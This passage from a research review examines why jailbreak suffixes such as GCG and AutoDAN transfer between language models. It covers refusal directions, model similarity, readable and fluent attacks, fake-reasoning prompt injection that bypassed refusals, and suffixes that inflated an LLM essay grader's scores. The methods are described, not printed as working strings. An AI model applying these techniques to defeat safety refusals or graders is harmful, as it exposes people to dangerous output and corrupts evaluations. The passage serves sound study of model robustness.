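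This result is compatible with that of Meade and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. If 3% of all suffixes transferred widely and the rest didn't transfer at all, a set of 50 would have a 78% chance (1 − 0.97^50) of containing at least one that transfers. A researcher who reports the best of 50 would usually find strong transfer, while one who averages over three would usually find almost none.

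The best suffix is better evidence of a common weakness than the average is, since one string that defeats several unrelated models is unlikely to do so by chance. The average shows how often the search finds that weakness. Results for the best suffix still need some discounting, because someone who tries 50 suffixes on GPT-3.5 and keeps the most successful one has used GPT-3.5's replies to choose it, which is a small search on the target. The best suffix may also differ between Mistral, Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

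Saiyed and colleagues transferred GCG suffixes between six newer models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Across the 30 ordered pairs, the median success rate was 8.75% (95% interval 6.25% to 13.75%), compared with 55% on the model used in the search. Suffixes from BEAST, which builds its strings from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, had a much lower success rate on the model used in the search, 19.35%, but still reached 15.25% on other models.

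Even 8.75% may overstate the effect of the GCG suffixes, because it includes any requests that the models would have answered without a suffix. Subtracting the rate at which the models answered the requests alone, as Meade and colleagues did, would have corrected for this.

A discussion on the Alignment Forum, *jailbreak steering generalization*, shows how the 2023 claim misled other researchers. One group reused existing GCG suffixes on Vicuna-13B and got a success rate of about 3%, while a reader expected more than 95%. The researchers replied that they had relied too much on the suffixes transferring. When they optimized suffixes for the model and the request, GCG performed about as well as other effective jailbreaks.

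A suffix's universality may affect how well it transfers. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, researchers optimized some strings on a single task and others on many tasks at once, always using Qwen3-4B. They then tried the strings on other models:

| Target | Made for one task | Made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
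| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The many-task strings did worse than the single-task strings on the source model but better on every other Qwen model. On Qwen3-32B they kept about three quarters of their success, while the single-task strings kept two fifths. A string that has to work on many tasks can't rely on the details of one task, which may also make it rely less on the details of one model.

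Very little of the effect carried over to models outside the Qwen family. Some of the success within the family may have come from the attacker's instruction, which each string contained in plain English alongside the optimized tokens. That instruction alone worked about 20 to 25% of the time on two of the four groups of tasks.

### Three measurements that predict success

These rates measure how often suffixes carry over to new cases, but don't explain why only some do. Ball and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' activations, using the 10,000 suffixes they had made for each of their four models. They use "transfer" to mean success on other requests to the same model (universality) as well as success on other models. Most of their results concern universality.

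They took three measurements at the end of the prompt. Refusal connectivity is how strongly the bare request activates the refusal direction r:

connectivity = activation without suffix · r

Suffix push is how much the suffix lowers that value. Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation perpendicular to r, which does not affect the other two measurements.

In an invented example, r has length 1 and points along the first of two axes. A bare request gives the activation (5, 2), and adding a suffix changes it to (1, 5). The connectivity is 5, the push is 5 − 1 = 4, and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 2 = 3.

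The researchers then used a logistic regression to predict whether a given suffix would work on a given request:

log odds of success = b₀ + b₁ × connectivity + b₂ × push + b₃ × shift + further terms

The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The further terms allow the three measurements to interact, and account for some requests being easy and some suffixes being strong for reasons the measurements don't capture. Ball and colleagues excluded every pair in which the suffix was made for that request, which left 990,000 pairs per model. They scaled each measurement so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average.

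| Suffixes made on → tried on | Connectivity | Push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B → same model | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna-13B → same model | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B → same model | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B → same model | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B → Qwen2.5-3B | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B → Llama-3.2-1B | −1.64 (not significant) | −0.99 (not significant) | 1.59 (not significant) |

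The push coefficient of 3.05 for Qwen means that one extra standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by e^3.05, or about 21. For a request and suffix that are average in every respect, the regression predicts about a 3% chance of success, which rises to about 39% with one more standard deviation of push. For Llama 3.2, the same increase multiplies the odds by only about 3.

Push has the largest coefficient on every model except Vicuna, where connectivity, or how strongly the request triggers refusal to begin with, matters most. The role of orthogonal shift is less clear. On its own, a larger shift is associated with more success on all four models. When the regression also includes push and connectivity, the coefficient for shift shrinks on every model and turns negative on Vicuna and Llama 2. This would happen if suffixes with a large push also tended to move the activation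 a long way in other directions.

These coefficients don't explain why a suffix made for one request or model should weaken the refusal signal for another. For requests with equal connectivity, a larger push means that less of the signal remains, as it would after almost any successful attack.

Whether a suffix works on a new request depends little on how similar that request is to the one the suffix was made for. Ball and colleagues measured similarity using both the model's own activations and a separate model that compares meaning. Suffixes transferred slightly more often between similar requests on every model, but similarity accounted for at most 4.8% of the variation in success, and for practically none on Vicuna. One would expect such a weak relationship if a suffix acts on refusal in general.

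### From Llama to Qwen, but not back

Only the last two rows of the table concern transfer between models, each covering 9,900 pairs. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2. The coefficients for transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen have the same signs as those for Qwen's own suffixes, which suggests that both kinds of suffix work on Qwen in much the same way. So few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 that no coefficient in the regression was significant.

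Ball and colleagues describe the asymmetry as transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. This might mean that a well-defended model forces the search to find stronger suffixes, or equally that Qwen is easy to attack with almost anything. The regression gives some support to the second reading. For an average pair, it estimates that Llama's suffixes have about a 0.2% chance of success on Qwen, compared with 3% for Qwen's own, so Llama's suffixes don't seem unusually powerful.

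So the evidence that push explains transfer between models comes from one pair of small models in one direction.

### What happened when researchers changed the factors

If push and connectivity cause success, changing them should change the success rate. Ball and colleagues had Vicuna reword each request in ten ways, which changed its connectivity, and measured how often suffixes then worked. Suffixes worked less often when connectivity was higher, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

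They also changed GCG's loss to reward suffixes for a larger push and, in a separate run, for a larger orthogonal shift. They tried six strengths of each reward on Llama 3.2. At the best strength, the attack's success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% for push and from 1.45% to 2.65% for orthogonal shift. The relative gains are large, but the rates are tiny, and the second gain amounts to 53 successes instead of 29. Choosing the best of six strengths also inflates the measured gains. At the highest strengths, both rewards made the attack worse.

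Llama 3.2 was an unlucky choice for this test, because push predicted success less well on it than on any other model. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks* used the same basic idea with much more success. It added a term to the loss that targets the model's "safety feature", and success on Llama-3 rose from 2% to over 56%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Ball and colleagues averaged over every suffix they made, including the many that hardly worked.

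The stronger attack also provides the best evidence that suppressing refusal in one model can suppress it in an unrelated one. Its suffixes worked on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5, 36% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o. These three closed models date from 2023 and 2024, and success fell with each newer one. Ball and colleagues tested their modified loss only on the model used in the search, so their experiment doesn't show whether a larger push makes suffixes transfer.

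### Whether similar models fail alike

Another way to explain transfer is to study the models instead of the suffixes. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, asked whether models that represent ordinary text similarly are also vulnerable to the same attacks. They compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, giving 380 ordered pairs.

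To measure similarity, they ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the last token's activation four fifths of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in that model. The similarity of two models is the Jaccard index of their lists. If the two lists for every instruction share 60 of their 100 entries, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Because the instructions are harmless, the measure shouldn't depend directly on how either model refuses.

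The study applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. It sampled ten replies to each prompt from each model and scored them with StrongREJECT. An attack's strength is its average score on the source model. The attack succeeds on the target model if at least one of that model's ten replies scores 0.5 or higher.

They then calculated how well an attack's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that failed. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source is useless as a predictor, and 1 means that it predicts success perfectly. The AUROC was never low for pairs of very similar models. It varied widely for dissimilar pairs, and some of those had high values too. The relationship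 between similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

A correlation between similar representations and transfer doesn't by itself show that the similarity causes the transfer. The most similar models tend to come from the same developer, so reused safety data or training methods could also explain it.

### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change the similarity directly by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. They trained a student model on a teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals so that it would not stop refusing. The student never trained on the teacher's response to a harmful request.

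They did this for three pairs from different families. When Qwen2.5-14B learned from Gemma-2-27B, the two models' similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning they shared about 59 of 100 neighbours instead of 44. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. In all three pairs, attacks that were strong on the student became more likely to succeed on the teacher.

They also ran an attack based on GCG on each student before and after distillation. In every comparison, the suffixes found after distillation transferred better to the teacher. This result matters more here than the main experiment, because only two of the 33 strategies there use GCG suffixes, and each appends a ready-made suffix that other researchers had already used for transfer. Those two strategies account for 626 of the 10,329 prompts (6%), so the overall pattern could look the same even if optimized suffixes behaved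 quite differently.

Angell and colleagues measured the gain using only attacks that were strong on the student, and training changes which attacks those are. If distillation on thousands of refusals made a student harder to attack, only the more powerful attacks would still qualify, and those would do better against any model. Testing the same attacks on a third model would show whether the gain comes from this selection or from the student's similarity to the teacher. If similarity is responsible, success should rise on the teacher but not on the third model.

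Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in how safety training covers unusual inputs. A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, makes the causal claim more firmly. It also reports that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than cipher-based ones, and suggests that ciphers rely on quirks of particular models. A gibberish suffix seems more similar to a cipher than to a persona.

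The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the models that Meade and colleagues built from Llama-2-7B. One of them started from the same pretrained weights as Llama-2-7B-Chat and was trained on its replies, so the two models' representations were probably very similar, though nobody measured this. Yet GCG jailbroke only one of the two within 100 steps.

Both findings can be true because the AUROC depends only on the ranking of attacks. Suppose one model answers 60% of attacks and another answers 3%. If the 3% are also the strongest attacks on the first model, the AUROC will be high even though very few attacks transfer. Shared representations might therefore influence which attacks work best, and safety training might determine how many work.

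### Similarity tested on GCG suffixes

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) ran a more direct test, using only GCG suffixes. It measured how similarly two models relate a set of harmful prompts to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, and correlated this with how often suffixes transferred between them. The correlation was +0.91 within a model family but −0.34 between families, where suffixes transferred slightly less often between more similar models. Three other measures of similarity gave the same pattern, with correlations from +0.57 to +0.74 within families and from −0.30 to −0.69 between them.

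Wertheizer and colleagues take the positive correlation within families as evidence that shared representations cause transfer. But similar models in the same family usually also share a vocabulary, training data and a safety training method, any of which could produce the correlation. The negative correlation between families is also a problem for their view, since transfer between families is what most needs explaining.

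They also used the idea to build a defence, by training a model to represent harmful prompts differently from a second model. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of transferred suffixes fell from 36% to about 1%. But the training had other parts, including one that pushes harmful prompts towards refusal. When they switched off the part that drives the representations apart, transfer fell to zero even though the two models' representations stayed about twice as similar (0.58 against 0.28). Driving the representations apart therefore wasn't needed to stop transfer, though it evidently helped with side effects, since the model refused many more harmless requests without it.

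Results for closely related models are more consistent. *One Leak Away* (2025) studies models fine-tuned from a public one. The researchers could predict from the public model's activations alone whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version they had not used to build the predictor. For models derived from Llama-2-7B-Chat, at least about 75% of the predictions were correct. How impressive this is depends on how often the jailbreaks worked, because a predictor that always guesses the more common outcome can also be accurate.

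### Other things models might share

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* offers a different explanation, that transfer depends mainly on what the attack targets. Attacks on an input that models share, such as text, should transfer readily, while attacks on a model's internal representations should transfer only to models whose representations are arranged similarly. An earlier version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), reports that attacks on language models' representations jailbroke those models but failed on others.

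If this account is right, GCG suffixes should transfer well because they are text, so their low average transfer rates are evidence against it. A defender could reply that the search chooses each token for its effect on one model's computation, so a suffix may behave more like an attack on that model's representations than like other text attacks.

Models may also share something simpler than a way of representing harmful requests. According to *SoK*, the attack with the highest average transfer rate, about 43%, exploits the tendency to continue from an opening such as "sure". Language models learn to continue text regardless of their developer or safety training, and GCG's affirmative target relies on the same tendency. Two models could therefore fail in the same way once they had begun to comply, even if a suffix had to act on different internal processes in each model to make it begin.

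## Whether readable attacks explain more than unreadable ones

When a gibberish suffix works on several models, researchers can suspect a shared weakness but can't tell from the string what it is. They can guess a cause from a readable string, but the guess is right only if the words they notice are the ones that caused the failure. For example, if a model stops refusing once a request is set in a novel, they might conclude that fiction weakens refusal, when other words in the prompt may be responsible.

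### Words that matched a bias in the data

The best precedent for inferring why a model fails from an adversarial string predates chat models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used a gradient-guided search much like GCG to look for short strings, called triggers, that change a model's answer whatever text they are attached to.

One of their tasks was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The models had learned this from SNLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs. The search was for a single word to put in front of the hypothesis. On pairs where the hypothesis follows, the word "nobody" cut one model's accuracy from 89% to 0.03%. It cut the accuracy of another model, which was not used in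 the search, from 91% to 0.5%.

Earlier research had found that some words in SNLI's hypotheses occur mostly with one label. Wallace and colleagues checked whether their triggers were such words, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word and label) / (p(word) × p(label))]

The PMI is zero if the word and the label are unrelated. Suppose a word appears in 1% of hypotheses and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. By chance, about 0.33% of hypotheses would be contradictions containing that word. If the real figure is 0.9%, the PMI is log 2.7, or about 1. "Nobody" ranked highest of all words for contradiction, and the other triggers also ranked high for their labels.

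The researchers then took high-PMI words from the data, without a search, and tried them as triggers. One model's accuracy fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". This is better evidence than the match, because the explanation predicted failures that no search had found.

It also shows that reading the triggers alone can mislead. A trigger's effect depended on how often the word had appeared with a label in training, which can be seen only in the data. Someone who saw only the triggers "nobody" and "never" would conclude that the model overreacts to negation, but "tv" isn't a negation and did slightly more damage than "no".

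The second task was answering questions by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. Each trigger contained the wrong answer the researchers wanted, surrounded by words the search had chosen. The trigger for "why" questions included "because", the word most strongly associated with the text just before answers to those questions. But one trigger for "who" questions included "how", which never appears within four words before an answer to a "who" question. The researchers also built twenty triggers per question type from high-PMI words, and the best of them worked barely better than inserting the wrong answer alone. Word associations therefore explain only part of the effect.

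The researchers got a better explanation from another test, in which they cut every question down to its question word. The triggers then worked 96% of the time for "why?" and every time for "who?", "when?" and "where?". The models apparently selected a phrase of the right type and made little use of the rest of the question.

Some triggers had no obvious interpretation. One, made of three unrelated words ending with an actor's surname, cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86% to 29%. Researchers could explain "nobody" because they could count words in the labelled data that the models had learned from. Developers of chat models seldom publish their safety data, so researchers can rarely do a similar count for those models.

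### How a search produces readable text

Wallace and colleagues suggested looking for grammatical triggers, which would be easier to interpret and harder to detect. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) soon presented triggers that looked natural to people, mainly to show that filters would miss them. Avoiding filters is still a common reason to make readable attacks on chat models.

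An unconstrained search rarely returns readable text because, as *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) points out, fluent text is a tiny part of all possible strings. Readable attacks therefore add a second term, which rewards text that a language model finds probable. In simplified form, the score of a candidate for the next token is

score = w × log p(target | text so far + candidate) + log p(candidate | text so far)

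The text so far includes the harmful request, and the weight w sets the trade-off between readability and the effect on refusal. The search returns gibberish again if w is very large, and produces smooth text that has no effect on refusal if w is very small.

In the following invented example, w is 1. Candidate B always makes the target more probable than candidate A does.

| Position in the text | Candidate | log p(target) | log p(candidate) | Score |
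|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many words would fit | A | −10 | −2 | −12 |
| Many words would fit | B | −8 | −3 | −11 |
| Only one ending fits | A | −10 | −0.1 | −10.1 |
| Only one ending fits | B | −8 | −9 | −17 |

Where many words would fit, the search picks a token that helps the attack. In the middle of a word or a set phrase, that token would make the text unreadable, so the search picks one that fits instead. A finished readable attack therefore contains some tokens that serve the attack and others that only keep the text fluent, and a reader can't tell which are which.

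### What interpretable AutoDAN found

In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built readable suffixes one token at a time, from left to right. Adding a readability term to GCG had worked badly. They suggest this is because changing an early word in a finished sentence can alter the meaning of everything after it.

Another group published a different method, also called AutoDAN, in the same month. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters jailbreaks that people have written, so its prompts resemble human ones. The method of Zhu and colleagues starts from scratch, so any resemblance to human jailbreaks is more interesting.

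The researchers sorted examples made on Vicuna-7B into two groups, both using strategies that people had already used in handwritten jailbreaks. Some suffixes moved the request into an unusual setting, such as a fictional world, a foreign language or programming code. Others added detailed instructions about the format of the answer. The researchers link this second strategy to competing objectives, the idea that a model's training to follow instructions can work against its training to refuse.

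The readable suffixes were extremely fluent. Their perplexity on Vicuna averaged 12, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary user prompts and about 288,000 for GCG suffixes. They also generalized well when the search had seen only one harmful request. These are the success rates on 25 other requests:

| Model | Request alone | GCG | Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4% | 44% | 78% |
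| Guanaco-7B | 28% | 58% | 69% |
| Pythia-12B | 84% | 89% | 82% |

The Pythia result is weak evidence, because that model answers most harmful requests even without an attack. When the search used 25 requests instead of one, GCG did better than AutoDAN on Vicuna, 96% to 88%. The fluency requirement seems to help mainly by keeping the search from overfitting to a single request.

Readable suffixes made on Vicuna also transferred better than GCG's unreadable ones. They succeeded on 66% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 29% to GPT-4, compared with 17% and 0% for GCG. Rakotonirina and colleagues mention a related 2023 finding that the machine-made prompts which transfer best contain more English words and depend less on word order.

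The transfer rates are too high, though, because they were measured by phrase matching. Zhu and colleagues checked this method by labelling 600 replies by hand. On GPT-3.5, the success rate was 73% by phrase matching and 57% by the human labels. On GPT-4, it was 23.5% and 10.5%. GPT-4 often went along with a request at first and then steered towards a harmless answer, which phrase matching counts as a success.

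The readability term could also explain some of the resemblance to human strategies. It rewards text that is likely to follow the request, and requests are usually followed by a setting, a format or further instructions. A search could therefore produce such text even if refusal had no particular weakness to fiction or formatting. The attacker's choice of target also affects the suffixes. When Zhu and colleagues translated the target into French, the suffixes changed to match. Researchers could separate these influences by generating suffixes with w set to zero and measuring how often the same strategies appear and how often they work.

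On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a more resistant model, the method's suffixes had to be much less readable to succeed more often. With the weight that worked on the other models, they succeeded on 11% of new requests. A larger weight raised this to 35%, compared with 12% for GCG, but also raised average perplexity from 225 to 769. Readable suffixes were easiest to find on the models with the weakest refusals, where an explanation of refusal is least needed.

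### Fluent text about something else

The text in the AutoDAN examples at least seems relevant to the request. *LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) presents fluent suffixes that don't seem relevant. Its method optimizes a set of vectors in place of the suffix, has the target model put those vectors into words, and repeats the process until the words themselves work as an attack.

The resulting suffixes read like passages about everyday subjects, such as a delayed delivery, a company's dividend policy or how fast two siblings read. On Llama-2-13B, they succeeded on 51% of requests, compared with 20% for GCG. On Llama-2-7B, the two methods' success rates were close, at 42% and 39%, and fell to 28% and 25.5% when scored with StrongREJECT.

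One possible explanation is that any harmless passage distracts the model from the request. *Deciphering the Chaos* (2024) similarly interprets a gibberish suffix optimized on Llama-2-13B as an instruction to add some information about Scotland after answering, which might draw attention to an innocent topic. Some replies to Li and colleagues' suffixes did mix the subject of the request with that of the suffix. One reply about robbing a bank advised patience, following a suffix in which someone waiting for a delivery was asked to be patient.

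Li and colleagues tested the distraction idea by having the models put random vectors into words. The resulting paragraphs were also readable, but they succeeded on only 2% to 5.5% of requests, depending on the model, so an unrelated passage is not enough by itself.

The gap between optimized suffixes and random passages may be smaller than it looks. The search could try up to 15 versions of a suffix and stopped at the first success, so the comparison was unequal if each random passage had only one attempt. On Llama-2-7B, where the random passages worked 2% of the time, 15 independent attempts would produce at least one success on about 26% of requests (1 − 0.98^15), compared with 42% for the optimized suffixes. On Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, the same calculation gives 57%, compared with 79%. Optimization still appears to help, but a good part of the effect could come from trying many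 harmless passages until one works.

Longer suffixes also worked more often. Success on Llama-2-7B rose from 13% with 50-token suffixes to 65% with 300-token ones. Reading a suffix, such as the paragraph about dividends, doesn't reveal any of these effects.

### Why a fluent prompt can mislead

A fluency requirement selects text that people find plausible, and people tend to explain plausible text whether or not their explanation is true. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest demonstration that a prompt's wording can be unrelated to its effect. The paper is about continuous prompts, which are lists of vectors that researchers optimize directly instead of choosing words. To read such a prompt, researchers usually replace each vector with the token whose own vector is closest to it.

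Khashabi and colleagues optimized continuous prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2, and added a term that pulled the vectors towards a text of their choice:

loss = task loss + γ × distance(prompt, chosen text)

The 62 chosen texts had nothing to do with the tasks, and included instructions for other tasks and random sentences. The prompts read almost exactly like these texts, yet accuracy typically fell by less than 2%. One prompt for sorting news articles by topic read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, but it scored 89%, about as well as prompts with no restriction on their wording. Prompts that read as correct descriptions of their task did no better than prompts that read as irrelevant text.

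Infinitely many vectors share the same closest token, so they all read as the same word, but they can affect the model differently. The accuracy loss was smaller in larger models, at 0.2% for the largest GPT-2 compared with 1.2% for the smallest.

A text attack doesn't have this hidden freedom, because each token always enters the model as the same vector. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the words of a readable suffix are irrelevant. But Khashabi and colleagues argue that searching for prompts that are both useful and readable has a similar problem, since the search can produce fluent text that has no sensible connection to the task.

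Even a search limited to fluent text has many candidates. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to about 12 reasonable choices per token, or roughly 10^54 texts of 50 tokens. Some of these could bypass refusal for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

Fluency also doesn't guarantee that people will understand a prompt better. *ADAPT* (2026) studies searches for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model, which a person then uses to judge what the feature represents. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not significantly change how interpretable people found the results. The paper also points out that an attack can often reach its goal through several mechanisms, so its success is weaker evidence of which one it used.

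Better search methods have made fluent text easier to produce without solving this problem. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) built *ContextBench*, a benchmark for fluent inputs that activate a chosen feature or behaviour. They found that existing methods did poorly at combining fluency with effectiveness, and improved the balance by having other language models help edit the inputs. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) starts from the desired reply and uses a model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text to write the prompt that comes before it. The resulting attacks had about the same perplexity as ordinary prompts. The paper presents this as a sign that they remain meaningful, but low perplexity only means that each word is likely to follow the previous ones.

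### Paraphrase, deletion and prediction

Paraphrasing a readable attack is one control that can help show whether it works for the reason it seems to. If the meaning is responsible, the paraphrase should work about as well as the original.

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports that its fluent suffixes, which average about three tokens, still work after paraphrasing, while gibberish suffixes do not. COLD-Attack, an earlier method with a fluency term, succeeded on 26% of requests behind a perplexity filter, but on only 1% when a defence randomly changed characters in the prompt. So a fluent suffix can still depend on its exact characters. However, this defence isn't a fair test of whether a suffix works through its meaning, because it is more likely to leave short suffixes intact. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a phrase of 15 characters stays intact about one time in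 five, and a string of 80 characters almost never does.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used rewording to show that a seemingly obvious interpretation of their attack was wrong. They had a language model write fake reasoning that imitated how the target model reasons before answering, then placed it in the user's message without optimizing the prompt. The fake reasoning gave a reason why answering the harmful request was acceptable. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time on six OpenAI models, most of which resisted standard jailbreaks almost completely.

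Reading these prompts would probably give a person the wrong explanation for their success, namely that the argument had persuaded the model. Absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When the researchers kept the argument and removed the characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%. The models seem to have treated the text as their own reasoning because of its style, and its argument hardly mattered.

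Ye and colleagues also measured this mistake inside the models. They wrapped identical neutral passages in the markers for different roles, such as the user or the model's own reasoning, and trained a classifier to identify the role from the models' activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers. It still gave the fake reasoning an average probability of 79% of being the model's own, compared with 29% for the reworded versions. Attacks with the lowest probabilities succeeded 9% of the time, and those with the highest succeeded 90% of the time. But half of these attacks were the reworded versions, so the trend partly reflects the difference between the two groups.

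Deletion is a second control, since removing the words that supposedly matter should weaken the attack more than removing others. In the question-answering experiments, removing any token from a trigger made it less effective on the model used in the search, but on another model, removing some tokens raised the success rate for "why" questions from 50% to 73%. Those tokens had apparently exploited a quirk of the first model, so deletion tests are more informative on a model that was not used in the search.

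The most demanding control is to predict new failures. A researcher who thinks that fictional settings weaken refusal should be able to write new ones without a search and find that they work better than additions of the same length that contain no fiction. Handwritten jailbreaks give interpretable AutoDAN some support of this kind, because people had found similar strategies independently. But this also means that the search added a limited amount, since it mostly rediscovered known strategies. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* provides a newer example, from classifiers that detect unsafe text. It interpreted neurons involved in GCG attacks and used them to predict readable failures, which carried over to much larger classifiers.

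### The word "user" in an essay grader

Few studies have traced part of a suffix to a cause in training and then removed that cause. Yamamura and Ganguli (2024) did so for a language model that grades school essays in *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*. Their suffixes raised grades instead of defeating refusal, but the search used GCG with a different loss.

They first found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that predicted the grade before the model had written anything. At the end of the prompt, the predicted and actual grades had a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9. They then searched for suffixes that moved the activation towards the highest grade:

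loss = −(activation · direction for the highest grade)

They ran the search ten times from different random seeds, took the three best suffixes and deleted tokens that contributed almost nothing. The remaining strings were half readable, a jumble of names, formatting words and praise. All three had the word "user" at or near the beginning. The loss didn't reward readability, so a preference for fluent text can't explain why the word recurred, although three suffixes are a small sample.

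To check whether the word "user" mattered, the researchers removed one token at a time and graded 200 essays with a different model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Removing "user" sharply reduced the gain in grades, while removing some other tokens made no difference.

They suspected that the effect came from Llama's chat template, which places the word "User" between special markers to show where the user's turn begins. The same word inside an essay might make the model treat the words after it as coming from the person who requested the grading, and adopt that person's favourable opinion. Replacing the words of praise with their opposites lowered the grades, which fits this explanation.

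The researchers then tested whether the template was the cause by fine-tuning the base model twice on the same roughly two million conversations, once with the normal template and once with a newly invented token in place of "user". The three suffixes raised grades far less on the model trained with the new token. Because the two models differed only in the template, this is good evidence that the template made these suffixes effective.

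The experiment doesn't show whether the particular word was responsible or whether any change to the template would have weakened suffixes made for the old one. Changing a different part of the template would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The researchers also retested only the old suffixes. The change removed one weakness, but a new search on the retrained grader might have found other strings that raise grades just as much, so the experiment doesn't establish that the grader became robust.

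Ye and colleagues' later results support the explanation. They embedded the same command in web pages using 212 framings, some of which said plainly that the text came from the user, and measured how strongly the model's activations identified the command as the user's. The framings that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% on this measure. Across 1,000 attempts, the AI agent that read the pages obeyed the command 2% of the time when the measure was lowest and 70% when it was highest. The measure still predicted success among framings that named the same source.

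## Whether suffix findings agree with independent accounts of refusal

Researchers have also studied refusal without optimized suffixes, using handwritten jailbreaks, comparisons of models before and after safety training, and analyses of which activations a refusal depends on. If their accounts agree with the suffix findings, both become more credible. But agreement is weaker evidence when the methods overlap, and several of these studies start from the same refusal direction that suffix researchers use.

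### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives. A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. The other is mismatched generalization. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining, so a model can understand some inputs that it never learned to refuse.

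They tested both ideas by designing attacks and comparing them with altered versions, using 32 requests based on the developers' own red-teaming. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests when asked to begin with an enthusiastic acceptance, and 6% when asked to begin with "Hello!" instead. It answered 25% when given rules that forbade apologies and words such as "cannot", and none when those rules were reversed.

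Requests written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, were used to test for mismatched generalization. GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the encoding. GPT-4 was capable enough to read Base64, but its safety training didn't cover requests written in it.

Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights and tested no optimized suffixes, but their two ideas have implications for suffixes. Competing objectives fits GCG's affirmative target well, because GCG searches for a string that produces the same kind of opening that the handwritten attack requests. If a suffix did nothing else, it would not help once that opening was already in place, but Ben-Tov and colleagues found that many suffixes still helped. Competing objectives could explain this if a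 suffix also strengthens the model's tendency to follow instructions throughout the reply, but broadening the idea this way makes it hard to falsify.

Mismatched generalization fits the finding that suffixes look like nothing in the safety data. It also fits the models that Meade and colleagues trained on a few hundred safety examples, which refused plain requests but not requests with a suffix. But the comparison with Base64 is loose, because Base64 disguises the request itself, whereas a suffix leaves it in plain English, the form that safety training covers best. Arditi and colleagues also found that random suffixes, which are also unfamiliar text, left the refusal signal high. So mismatched generalization may explain why models have no defence against suffixes, but it can't explain why one meaningless string works and another fails.

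*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two ideas as a prominent hypothesis about failures whose causes remain poorly understood.

### Safety in the first few tokens

A more specific account comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

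p(harmful answer) = p(first token) × p(rest of the answer | first token)

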